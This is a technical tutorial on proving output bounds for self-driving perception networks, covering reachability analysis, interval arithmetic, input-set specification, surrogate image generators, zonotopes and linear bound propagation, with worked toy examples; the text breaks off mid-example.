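# Proving Bounds on What a Self-Driving Car's Perception Network Can Output: Reachable Sets and Interval Methods

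## What is being bounded, and what counts as a proof

A self-driving car carries cameras and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A *perception network* is a neural network that turns this sensor data into quantities the driving software uses, such as the distance to an obstacle or the car's offset from the lane centre. A network trained on example data can give a badly wrong output for an image only slightly different from one it handles well. Verification here means a mathematical proof that no input from a stated set produces a bad output, or that no drive from a stated set of starting conditions ends in a collision.

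The main tool is *reachability analysis*, which Althoff, Frehse and Girard define in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* as computing the states a system can reach from all initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. Engineers developed such methods for ordinary machines long before they applied them to neural networks. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the methods for systems controlled by a neural network as combining two toolkits with separate origins, one for networks and one for dynamical systems without learned parts.

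### The loop

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes for it using one camera. Four equations describe the arrangement, in the form that Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give them:

- image: z = p(x)
- estimate: y = nn(z) = g(x) + e
- control: u = h(y)
- next state: x′ = f(x, u)

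The state x consists of the true distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The function p models the camera and the scene in front of it, and maps a state to an image z. The perception network nn maps the image to an estimate y. The function g maps the state to the quantity the network should estimate, here d, and the perception error e is the difference between the estimate and the true value. (Geng and colleagues write v for this error; here v is the speed.) The controller h turns the estimate into a braking command u, and f models the car's motion over one time step, giving the next state x′. The cycle then repeats from x′.

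In a version of the loop simple enough to check by hand, the car starts between 59 and 61 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the controller reads y every tenth of a second. If y is 35 m or less, the controller brakes fully and the speed falls by 0.8 m/s in that step; otherwise the speed does not change. In each step the distance shrinks by a tenth of the current speed. This is much cruder than a usable vehicle model, but it has the same structure. A full stop from 20 m/s takes 25 steps and covers 26 m.

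Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues use the same four parts (sensor, perception, controller, dynamics) in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025), and note that adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping systems already on the road resemble this scheme. The scheme leaves out other sensors and moving surroundings. The parts differ greatly in how hard they are to analyze. Older verification techniques can handle h and f. Every weight in the network nn is known, but there may be millions or billions of them. Nobody can write down p exactly, since it would have to cover every road surface and every kind of light. The second form of the estimate, g(x) + e, is so important because a bound on e lets us drop both the image and the network from the analysis.

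### Reachable sets and what they prove

A *reachable set* is the set of all values that a network's output or a vehicle's state can take, given a set of starting values and disturbances. For the network alone, it contains the output nn(z) for every image z in a chosen set Z. For the car, it contains every state the car could be in at a given time, across all permitted starting states and errors.

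*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) notes that reachable sets can be computed exactly only in rare special cases, even for vehicles with linear equations of motion. For networks, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) cites a proof that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Most tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, which is a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually some values that cannot occur.

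Suppose that every image in Z shows the obstacle at 30 m, under some range of lighting, and that the property to prove is y ≤ 35, so that the car brakes on all of them. Suppose also that the true outputs fill the interval [28, 33], though nobody knows this. A tool returns [26, 34.5]. Every true output lies in that interval, and no number in it exceeds 35, so no true output exceeds 35. In symbols, let R be the reachable set, R̂ the over-approximation and U the unsafe set. If R ⊆ R̂ and R̂ ∩ U = ∅, then R ∩ U = ∅. The proof does not require R̂ to be tight, or anyone to know how loose it is. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) uses the same implication to show that users can interrupt its tool, DeepNNC, at any iteration and still trust a positive answer, because the tool's current set already encloses the true one.

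Suppose a looser tool returns [25, 37] for the same images. This interval overlaps the unsafe outputs, but that neither proves nor disproves the property. Some image could really yield 36, or the excess could be an artefact of the computation, as it is here. The literature calls such an artefact a spurious counterexample. To disprove the property, one must find an actual image in Z with an output above 35, or compute an *inner-approximation*, a set that lies wholly inside the reachable set, and show that it overlaps U. For linear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues compute both kinds of set and refine them automatically until one of them proves or disproves the property.

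A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". All of them are sound, but several give up completeness for speed. Under the survey's definitions, "violated" from an incomplete method means only that the method did not prove the property, because it can return "violated" when its over-approximation extends outside the permitted set, even if the property holds.

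In testing, one bad output on one permitted image disproves the property, but any number of good outputs leaves the untested images open. Even a tiny image of 1,000 pixels has 3^1000, or about 10^477, possible versions if each pixel can stay as it is or move one grey level up or down. A set-based method covers all of them in one computation. However, Mitra and colleagues note that engineers can apply simulation and road testing to the full-scale system, which is mostly not possible with proofs. A road test includes the real camera and brakes, while a proof covers only the sets and equations that somebody wrote down, so its value for the real car depends on how well those match it.

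### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The simplest over-approximations are intervals. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. The difference runs from the smallest possible difference to the largest, so [3, 5] − [1, 2] = [3 − 2, 5 − 1] = [1, 4]. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the ends. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4], those products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8].

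Most networks in this literature also use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the output interval, so ReLU([−2, 3]) = [0, 3].

These rules are enough to bound the output of a neuron, which forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU. Suppose the inputs are a in [0, 1] and b in [2, 3], and the sum with its constant is 2a − b + 1. Then 2a lies in [0, 2] and −b in [−3, −2], so the sum lies in [−2, 1]. After ReLU, the neuron's output lies in [0, 1], which is the tightest correct interval.

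On a computer, interval arithmetic has to round outwards, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up. The exact sum of [0.1, 0.8] and [0.06, 0.08] is [0.16, 0.88]. Rounding both ends to the nearest tenth gives [0.2, 0.9], which invalidates the proof because it leaves out the possible values between 0.16 and 0.2. Rounding outwards gives [0.1, 0.9], which contains the exact interval. Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, explains that common processors support this directed rounding, so the enclosure can be rigorous in floating-point arithmetic too.

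Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for a single operation, but often not for a chain of operations. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always zero, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. This is called the *dependency problem*. In Kearfott's example, x(x − 1) on the same interval, the rules give [0, 1] × [−1, 0] = [−1, 0], while the true range is [−1/4, 0]. Rewriting the expression as (x − 1/2)² − 1/4, where x occurs only once, gives the exact range.

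Nobody can rewrite a realistic network that way, because each input feeds many neurons and later layers combine their outputs. For example, suppose a network with one input x has one neuron that computes ReLU(x) and another that computes ReLU(1 − x), and the network outputs their sum. For every x in [0, 1] the output is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each neuron by [0, 1] and the output by [0, 2].

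The bound [0, 2] is sound, but it is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. Splitting the input into [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1] tightens the bound to [1/2, 3/2] on each half, and smaller pieces tighten it further, but halving the range of each of 1,000 pixels would create 2^1000 pieces. The other remedy is to propagate a set through the network that records how the neurons depend on each other, such as a zonotope.

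### Three questions that people often confuse

A proof might show that the network's output stays in a given range for a given set of images, that its estimate is close to the truth, or that the car stays safe. It is easy to mistake a proof of one of these claims for a proof of another.

*Open-loop verification* answers the output-range question, which concerns only the network. For example, the bound y ≤ 35 for all z in Z does not involve the true distance. A network that outputs 20 m for every image satisfies this bound, even though it would make the car brake on an empty road.

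Closeness to the truth is a relation between y and d, such as |y − d| ≤ 5. Mitra and colleagues call such a relation a *perception contract* and stress that it is not an input-output property of the network. Network verification cannot prove it because the true distance d is not part of the network's input. In the example above, a bound on the output bounded the error only because we had assumed that every image in Z shows an obstacle at 30 m. Justifying that assumption requires a camera model or data.

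Whether the car stays safe depends on how all four equations interact over time, and analyzing this is called *closed-loop verification*. Tran and Xiang distinguish it from open-loop verification by its specification, which constrains the states of the physical system rather than the network's outputs.

In the toy car example, accuracy and safety are only loosely connected. If the distance error is at most E metres in either direction, the controller can fail to brake only while d is greater than 35 − E. One step after the last such failure, the car is still more than 33 − E metres from the obstacle. It brakes at every reading from then on and needs at most 26 m to stop, so it stops short of the obstacle whenever E is 7 m or less, even though a 7 m error is large for a distance estimate. Lowering the braking threshold from 35 m to 30 m reduces the tolerable error to 2 m, with the same network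 and the same images. Only overestimates of the distance do harm, because an underestimate makes the car brake early.

Geng and colleagues describe how a closed-loop tool reaches such a conclusion. From an initial set and a bound on the error, it computes sets X₁, …, X_T that contain every possible state at each step, then checks that none includes an unsafe state. If E = 5, the toy car is between 39 and 41 m away at 20 m/s after ten steps without braking. The estimate then lies in [34, 46], which includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the tool must allow for both braking and not braking. The next box has d in [37, 39] and v in [19.2, 20].

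That box contains the pair d = 39, v = 19.2, which cannot occur because a car that braked was at most 40 m away and is now at most 38 m away. This is the dependency problem again, this time between distance and speed, and the impossible states are carried into the next step with the possible ones. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) describes how such errors can accumulate over time, an effect known as wrapping, until the bounds are too wide to prove anything. Some methods work backwards from the collision to the states that can lead to it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* notes that the backward set shows from which states safety is guaranteed, while the forward set shows only whether it is guaranteed from one chosen set of starting states.

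The closed-loop result establishes that the toy car stops in time if the error never exceeds 5 m. Much of the difficulty of the whole subject is in proving that such a condition holds, and Geng and colleagues warn that a worst-case bound on the error may need strong assumptions.

The work therefore begins by stating the inputs and the property exactly. The next steps are to bound the network's outputs and tighten those bounds with a practical amount of computation, including for networks that output object boxes. Where no usable model of the images exists, the proof has to rely on a bound on the perception error instead. A vehicle model then turns either kind of bound into sets of positions and speeds over time. The last step is to check that the claimed proof is valid.

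## Stating the inputs and the property to prove

An open-loop property needs a set Z of images and a set of acceptable outputs. The acceptable outputs usually take a line or two to write down. Z is much harder to write down, because a verification tool needs it as constraints on the brightness values that make up an image, one per pixel, or three per pixel in a colour image. Nobody knows how to turn "all images of a car 30 m ahead" into such constraints, since the car may be white or black, wet or dusty, in low sun or half hidden behind a lorry. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method exists for modelling the range of images a system might encounter.

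The input set Z should contain the images the car's camera will record and leave out images unlike any of them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that if Z contains every possible image, the tool always finds a counterexample, but experts reject it because it is something like an image without any texture, far from anything a car's camera records.

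### Boxes of pixel values

The simplest choice starts from one recorded image z⁰ and lets every pixel value change by at most ε:

Z = {z : |zᵢ − z⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

Interval arithmetic can start directly from such a box, and many image benchmarks in the yearly competition for verification tools use this kind of box. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes one of these benchmarks, for networks that recognise traffic signs. The benchmark uses three test images for each network and sets ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

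A box covers sensor noise and the small changes an attacker might make to fool the network. It does not extend far from z⁰, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not carry over to the next. Even a slight camera movement usually produces an image outside the box. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and z⁰ shows the edge of a lane marking, with white pixels (1) on one side and black pixels (0) on the other. If camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change from 0 to 1. A box around z⁰ then needs ε = 1 to contain the shifted image, and a box that large contains every possible image.

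For a patch or an occlusion, the box is wide in one place and has no width elsewhere. If P is the set of covered pixels, then

Z = {z : 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for i in P, and zᵢ = z⁰ᵢ for all other i}

This covers a sticker on a sign or dirt on the lens, whatever its colour or pattern, as long as it stays inside P. Each position of the patch needs its own proof, and a 5 × 5 pixel patch can sit in 60 × 60 = 3,600 places on a 64 × 64 image. The set excludes any effect outside the patch, such as a shadow. Other sets lie between the patch and the full box and perturb only some of the pixels. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in which the sets range from one randomly chosen pixel to all 150,528 input values.

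### Camera motion and other geometric changes

A camera that turns by one degree may change every pixel, but a single number, the angle, determines all of these changes. It therefore makes sense to describe Z by that number:

Z = {T(z⁰, κ) : κ in K}

Here κ holds a few parameters, such as an angle, a shift or a change in brightness, and K is their permitted range. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) defines T in three operations. First, T maps each pixel of the new image back to its source point in the old image. That point usually falls between pixels, so T interpolates between the values of the neighbouring pixels. Finally, T multiplies the result by a contrast factor and adds a brightness term.

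Bound-propagation tools work better with simple constraints on each pixel than with T itself. DeepG, a method from 2019, computes these constraints. For each pixel, it finds two linear functions of κ that bound the pixel's value from below and above for every κ in K. It samples transformations to find good candidates, then refines them until they hold over all of K.

A row of pixels shows why linear functions can give tighter bounds than intervals. Suppose 0 is black and 1 is white, every pixel to the left of pixel A is white, and A and its right-hand neighbour B are black. If the picture shifts right by s pixels, with s between 0 and 2, A brightens first, with value min(1, s), followed by B, with value max(0, s − 1). The line s/2 is a lower bound on A and an upper bound on B, so A ≥ s/2 ≥ B for every shift. This proves that A is never darker than B. A pixel-wise box gives both pixels the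 range [0, 1], so it admits images in which A is black and B is white.

These sets cover rotation, shifting, scaling and brightness changes, but only when the whole image changes in the same way, which rarely happens in real scenes. When a car moves sideways, a parked car nearby shifts across the image more than the house behind it, and part of the house that was not visible in z⁰ comes into view. Estornell and colleagues address the first problem, the uneven shift, by bounding each element of the scene separately.

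The method first divides the scene into a background b and n movable elements. Each element has its own picture zᵢ and a mask αᵢ, which is 1 on the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere. The method then writes each element's movement as a function of the state. One example is Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms. The first arm rotates by an angle θ₁. The second rotates by θ₂ and also shifts with the end of the first arm, by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the first arm in pixels. For a given range of angles, DeepG bounds every pixel of each moved picture and mask.

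To put the scene back together, Estornell and colleagues use *alpha-blending*, the rule in computer graphics for laying partly transparent pictures on top of each other:

z = b ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ) + Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ ∏_{j>i} (1 − αⱼ)

The background is visible where no element covers it, and element i is visible where no later element covers it. This formula multiplies uncertain quantities together, so the result is no longer linear. CROWN, a method that encloses a function between two linear functions, bounds these products. This gives lower and upper linear bounds on every pixel of the full image, valid for every state in the chosen range.

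Suppose that at one pixel the background has the value 0.3, the element has the value 0.8 and the mask value α lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The blend is 0.3(1 − α) + 0.8α = 0.3 + 0.5α, which lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately by [0.12, 0.24] and [0.16, 0.48]. Their sum gives the wider range [0.28, 0.72] because of the dependency problem. A method that carries linear functions of α through the sum keeps the exact range.

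Estornell and colleagues took between 4 and 26 seconds, depending on the system, to compute the bounds on one set of 100 × 100 pixel colour images. All their scenes are drawings from simple simulators. The method needs a scene that divides into elements whose movement follows from the state. They acknowledge that a real scene would require further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

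### Exact models of simple scenes

If a scene is simple enough, the image can be calculated from the state. The set of input images is then Z = {p(x) : x in X}, where X is a set of states and p is a known formula. This is usually the pinhole camera formula, in which a point at sideways offset X₀ and depth D lands on the sensor at fX₀/D, where f is the focal length. The camera then rounds this position to a pixel.

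In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) apply the formula to an aircraft that lands by camera. They model the runway as two line segments and the image as 16 × 16 pixels that are each on or off. They rebuild the camera as a ReLU network with hand-set weights and connect it to the controller network, so that an ordinary verification tool can analyze both as one. A ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, so it can't divide by D. They therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, instead of in metres. In these coordinates, a few ReLUs can test whether a line crosses one of a pixel's four edges, which determines whether the pixel is on. The camera network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 17,408 per line at this image size. It reproduces the pinhole camera's images exactly for every position in X, but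 those images contain only the two runway lines.

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues handle richer scenes, building a road with tree-like obstacles out of coloured triangles, as a computer game does. Their method relies on a digital camera recording the same image from many nearby positions, because each corner of each triangle stays within the same pixel. They call a set of such positions an *image-invariant region*. If a pixel is w wide on the sensor and the focal length is f, a corner at depth D stays in its pixel over a sideways range of wD/f. For the 49-pixel-wide camera in their experiments, that is about 15 cm at a depth of 10 m. For a camera with the same lens and 1,920 pixels across, it is less than 4 mm. The regions are smaller still when many corners are in view, because the camera has to stay within the range of every one.

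The method divides a set of starting positions into such regions as follows:

1. A constraint solver picks any position in the set, and the program renders the image from there.
2. For each visible corner, the program writes down the inequalities that keep it in its pixel. After multiplication by the depth, these are linear in the camera's position. Further constraints ensure that the same corners stay in view, and that triangle edges that cross the border of the view still cross it in the same pixel.
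3. Together the constraints describe a polyhedron, which is an image-invariant region. The program removes it from the set and returns to the first step until no positions remain.

The image is the same everywhere in a region, so the network's output is too. The program therefore has to run the network only once per region and doesn't need to compute bounds for the network. It then moves the whole region according to the resulting command, checks whether the space the region sweeps through touches a triangle, and divides the new region again.

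Habeeb and colleagues tested this on a network that had steered a real drone along roads by choosing between left, straight on and right. Each test covered a 9.5 m flight from a starting cube of at most 1 cm³. The basic method timed out after 30 minutes on nine of the eleven safe scenes. A second version merges regions that lead to the same command, then checks whether any collision it finds is genuine. It proved safety in all eleven scenes, taking 3 to 40 minutes each, but for the largest scene the proof covered only a quarter of the cube.

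Those starting sets are tiny compared with the 2 m range of starting distances in the toy car example. The scene is also motionless, and the drone always faces the same way. Mitra and colleagues note that there can be as many regions as different images the camera can record. They report that later work, which groups images into "interval images", scales substantially better.

### Surrogate image models

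Where nobody can write a formula for the images, a network can learn to produce them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) proposes a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, for this. A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. In a verification problem, the generator G takes the state x and a few *latent variables* w, which stand for everything else that affects the image. The input set is

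Z = {G(x, w) : x in X, w in W}

The verifier connects G to the perception network and analyzes nn(G(x, w)) as a single network whose inputs are a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

One of the competition benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe closely matches the running example. Its generator takes a distance and four latent variables and produces a camera image, 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, of a vehicle at that distance ahead. Another benchmark uses a generator for an aircraft that taxies along a centre line. Its inputs are two state variables, the sideways position and the heading error, and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. A third benchmark, which does not depend on a state, uses a generator that produces distorted versions of a handwritten digit, and the task is to prove that a classifier still classifies the digit correctly.

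A surrogate can cover a range of distances and appearances at once, including variations that have no formula. It misses anything the generator did not learn and anything outside the chosen range W of the latent variables.

### Describing the images from inside the network

Cheng and colleagues studied a network from Audi that reads a camera image and outputs the next waypoint for the car and the car's orientation there. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering to the far left". A person can easily tell from an image whether the road bends to the right, but nobody can express this condition in pixel values. Instead of modelling images, Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a small second network on labelled images to make the same judgement.

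This second network, the *input-property characteriser*, takes as input the values of the neurons in one of the Audi network's last layers, not the image. Here n is the list of these values, h(n) is the characteriser's output (1 for a right-hand bend, 0 otherwise), and r(n) is the Audi network's output, which the remaining layers compute from n. The verification tool searches for an n with h(n) = 1 for which r(n) is a bad output. If no such n exists and the characteriser is always right, no image of a right-hand bend leads to a bad output, because every image produces some n. The tool can therefore ignore all the layers before n, which make up most of the network.

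However, most lists n do not come from any realistic image, and the tool is likely to find a bad one among them. Propagating all possible images through the earlier layers would give sound bounds on n, but those bounds would again include the textureless images. Cheng and colleagues instead record the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images. If a neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the proof assumes that it always will. Because these ranges are often too loose, they sometimes also record the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. For two neurons that each range over [0, 1] but never differ by more than 0.1, the extra constraint rules out about four fifths of the possible pairs.

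New images may produce values outside these ranges, so a monitor in the car checks every image and raises a warning when this happens. The proof applies only when there is no warning, so the car needs some other safe response when there is one.

The characteriser has no such monitor. If it outputs 0 for an image that shows a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image. Let γ be the probability that this happens, which has to be estimated from data. Cheng and colleagues then claim only a statistical guarantee, with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network behaves safely on the training images that the characteriser misses.

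With images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network's output never steers the car to the far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers the car straight on there, and they suspect the fault lies in the network. They also could not build a characteriser for some conditions. The one for traffic in adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the network outputting only a waypoint, and so discarding unrelated information before its last layers. This is a serious restriction, because a safety engineer would want to use conditions such as traffic in the next lane.

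### Writing the output property

A traffic-sign classifier outputs a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. For the 43 German signs in the competition benchmark, "the network recognises the stop sign" means that y_stop > yⱼ for each of the other 42 classes j. The competition's file format instead encodes the violation, which is that yⱼ ≥ y_stop for at least one of those 42 classes. The property holds if no image in Z satisfies this condition.

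A weaker property may be enough for safety, for example that the network never mistakes the stop sign for a priority-road sign. An input violates this property only if its priority-road score is at least as high as all 42 others. The property still allows the network to confuse the stop sign with, say, a no-entry sign.

For a network that outputs numbers, the property is usually an interval or a set of linear inequalities. The distance property y ≤ 35 from the toy example sets only an upper limit, but a lane-offset estimate usually needs a lower limit too. If every image in Z shows a car 0.2 m to the right of the centre, the property might be 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.4. A waypoint has two coordinates, so the acceptable outputs form a region of the road surface, such as a polygon described by a few linear inequalities. Cheng and colleagues again describe the bad outputs, using linear inequalities that must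 all hold. Since the layers they analyze are also piecewise linear, exact solvers can handle the whole problem. Object detectors need properties about how much a predicted box overlaps the true one.

If a network steers directly, the property limits its steering command, for example to no more than 5° to the left on any image of a right-hand bend. Santa Cruz and Shoukry derive such limits for a landing aircraft by dividing its possible states into small regions and calculating how far the command may vary within each region before the landing could fail. The network verifier then checks that the command stays within those limits.

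A surrogate also allows the accuracy of an estimate to be stated as a property of a network, because the combined network nn(G(d, w)) has the true distance d as an input. In the vehicle-distance benchmark, the predicted distance y must stay in an interval that has the same centre as the range of d but is slightly wider. If d lies in [29.5, 30.5] and the tool proves that y lies in [29, 31], then the error is at most 1.5 m. A direct bound on the error, such as |y − d| ≤ 1, relates the output to the input, which the competition's file format does not support. In a taxiing benchmark, an added connection copies the inputs to the output to get around this limit.

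### Whether a surrogate's images match the world's

A bound of 1.5 m obtained this way holds for the generator's images, but not necessarily for a real camera's. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that such learned models have no formal guarantee of representing the camera, only tests on samples. Estornell and colleagues similarly warn that these methods may not produce true over-approximations.

Besides leaving out some weather and unusual vehicles, a generator with five inputs can reach only a surface of at most five dimensions in a space with a thousand or more. A real photograph, with its sensor noise, will practically never lie exactly on that surface, so the proof doesn't cover it unless the network treats it like the nearest generated image. Adding a pixel-wise box of radius ε around every generated image would cover the noise, but the larger set is harder to verify, and someone would still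 have to show that real images lie within ε of a generated one.

Users of surrogates have several replies. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* states its guarantees only for the images that the generator models, and adds a recall metric to evaluate how well those images capture the plausible ones. This is an honest way to state the result, but a score computed from sample images can only reveal that some plausible images are missing, not prove that the generator covers them all.

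*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) defends the approach by pointing out that there is no known way to model which real images are possible in a given state, and that a surrogate allows analysis beyond simulation and testing. This is a good argument for using a surrogate to look for faults, because each counterexample comes with a state and an image that an engineer can inspect. But the argument does not show that a property proved for generated images also holds for real images from the road.

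Habeeb and colleagues, whose scenes are synthetic but not learned, cite track tests by Fremont and colleagues. In those tests, 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a real track, and 93.3% of the safe ones stayed safe. The remaining one in fifteen safe runs became unsafe, which is far too many for a safety guarantee. Mitra and colleagues add that mathematical models of the camera are also approximations. Perception contracts and statistical bounds use data instead of an image model to bound the error, and that data can include images from real cameras.

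## Computing output bounds layer by layer

Given Z and the property as constraints, a program has to bound every output the network can produce on Z. Most networks alternate between two kinds of layer. An *affine layer* multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b. An *activation function* such as ReLU then acts on each resulting number separately.

ReLU layers are usually harder to handle than affine layers. Suppose the input a to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves a unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called *unstable*, and no single linear formula gives its output over the whole range because ReLU has a kink at zero.

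A network with two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The inputs x₁ and x₂, such as the brightness of two pixels, each lie in [0, 1]. Their sum is never negative, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the second neuron is unstable. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂; otherwise y = x₁ + x₂. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2].

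### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* applies interval arithmetic to a whole layer at once. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre and a radius, which is half its width. If the inputs to an affine layer have centres c and radii r, its outputs have

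c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The minus signs have to go because a negative weight flips an interval but does not make it narrower. The method then applies ReLU to the two ends, c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. The same step works for sigmoid, tanh and any other activation that never decreases.

In the example, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ then has centre 1 and radius 1, and the difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and radius 1. ReLU turns [0, 2] and [−1, 1] into [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output has centre 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the bound is [−1, 2]. The lower bound is loose because of the dependency problem. An output of −1 would require h₁ to be 0 while h₂ is 1, but h₁ is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only if x₁ is 1.

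Representing each interval by its centre and radius takes two matrix multiplications per layer, instead of the four needed with lower and upper ends. Computing the bounds for the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice. Gowal and colleagues took the basic idea from earlier work and used it to train networks, since it is fast enough to repeat at every training step. They warn that the bounds are often loose for an arbitrary network.

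Subtracting formulas before computing intervals also removes some of the looseness in the last layer. Proving that a classifier prefers class A to class B requires only a bound on the difference between the two scores. Suppose the scores are h and h − 1, with h in [0, 2]. Their intervals, [0, 2] and [−1, 1], overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. Subtracting the formulas first gives a difference of exactly 1. Because the last layer is affine, a program can always merge the subtraction into that layer's weights.

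### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of line segments. In practice, this means writing every value in a layer as a linear expression in shared *noise symbols* s₁, …, s_p, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1:

a = c + g₁s₁ + … + g_p s_p

For a whole layer, c and the gᵢ are vectors, and the gᵢ are the zonotope's *generators*. The expressions for two neurons that depend on the same input share a symbol, so the zonotope records how the neurons vary together. An affine layer is computed exactly by multiplying the centre and every generator by W and adding b to the centre. The range of a single value is c plus or minus |g₁| + … + |g_p|.

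In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5s₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5s₂. The first affine layer gives

- x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂
- x₁ − x₂ = 0.5s₁ − 0.5s₂

An unstable ReLU has to become linear again before the computation can continue. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, restate the usual way of doing this, which comes from earlier work on zonotopes. Take the slope λ = u/(u − l). Between l and u, ReLU lies between the parallel lines λa and λ(a − l). A new noise symbol covers the gap between them:

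h = λa + μ + μs_new, where μ = −ul / (2(u − l))

For the second neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. Its output becomes h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25s₁ − 0.25s₂ + 0.25s₃, and subtraction gives

y = 0.75 + 0.25s₁ + 0.75s₂ − 0.25s₃

The absolute values of the symbols' coefficients add up to 1.25, so y lies in [−0.5, 2]. The upper bound is exact. The lower bound comes from x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the neuron's input and true output are both 0. The upper line has the value 0.5 there, so the zonotope allows h₂ = 0.5 and y = −0.5.

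Sigmoid and tanh also need a band. The band's slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u, and its height is just enough to contain the curve. On [−1, 1], sigmoid stays within 0.035 of the line 0.5 + 0.197a, so bounding it loses much less precision than bounding a ReLU over the same input range.

Each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol. A 32 × 32 grey image in a pixel-wise box starts with 1,024 symbols, and every affine layer multiplies all the generators accumulated so far. A program can replace a zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it, which saves time but loses precision. According to Tran and Xiang, AI2, an early verifier based on zonotopes, could handle networks of up to 50,000 neurons.

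### Linear bound propagation

*Linear bound propagation* works backwards from the output and encloses it between two linear functions of the network's input. CROWN, which Estornell and colleagues used to bound blended images, comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For a ReLU network it works as follows:

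1. For each unstable neuron, choose an upper line and a lower line. The upper line is λ(a − l), the same as for the zonotope. The lower line is αa, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
2. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. For an upper bound on the output, replace each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. For a lower bound, do the opposite.
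3. The result is linear in the neurons' inputs, which are affine functions of the layer before. Multiply out and repeat the substitution, layer by layer, until only the network's own inputs remain.
4. Find the largest or smallest value of this linear function on the input box. For weights w and a constant k, these values are w·c + k ± |w|·r.

The lines in the first step depend on l and u, so the program must apply the same procedure to every neuron in the earlier layers before it can bound the output.

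In the example, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no lines. The lower bound on y needs the upper line for h₂, which is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, because h₂ has a negative weight:

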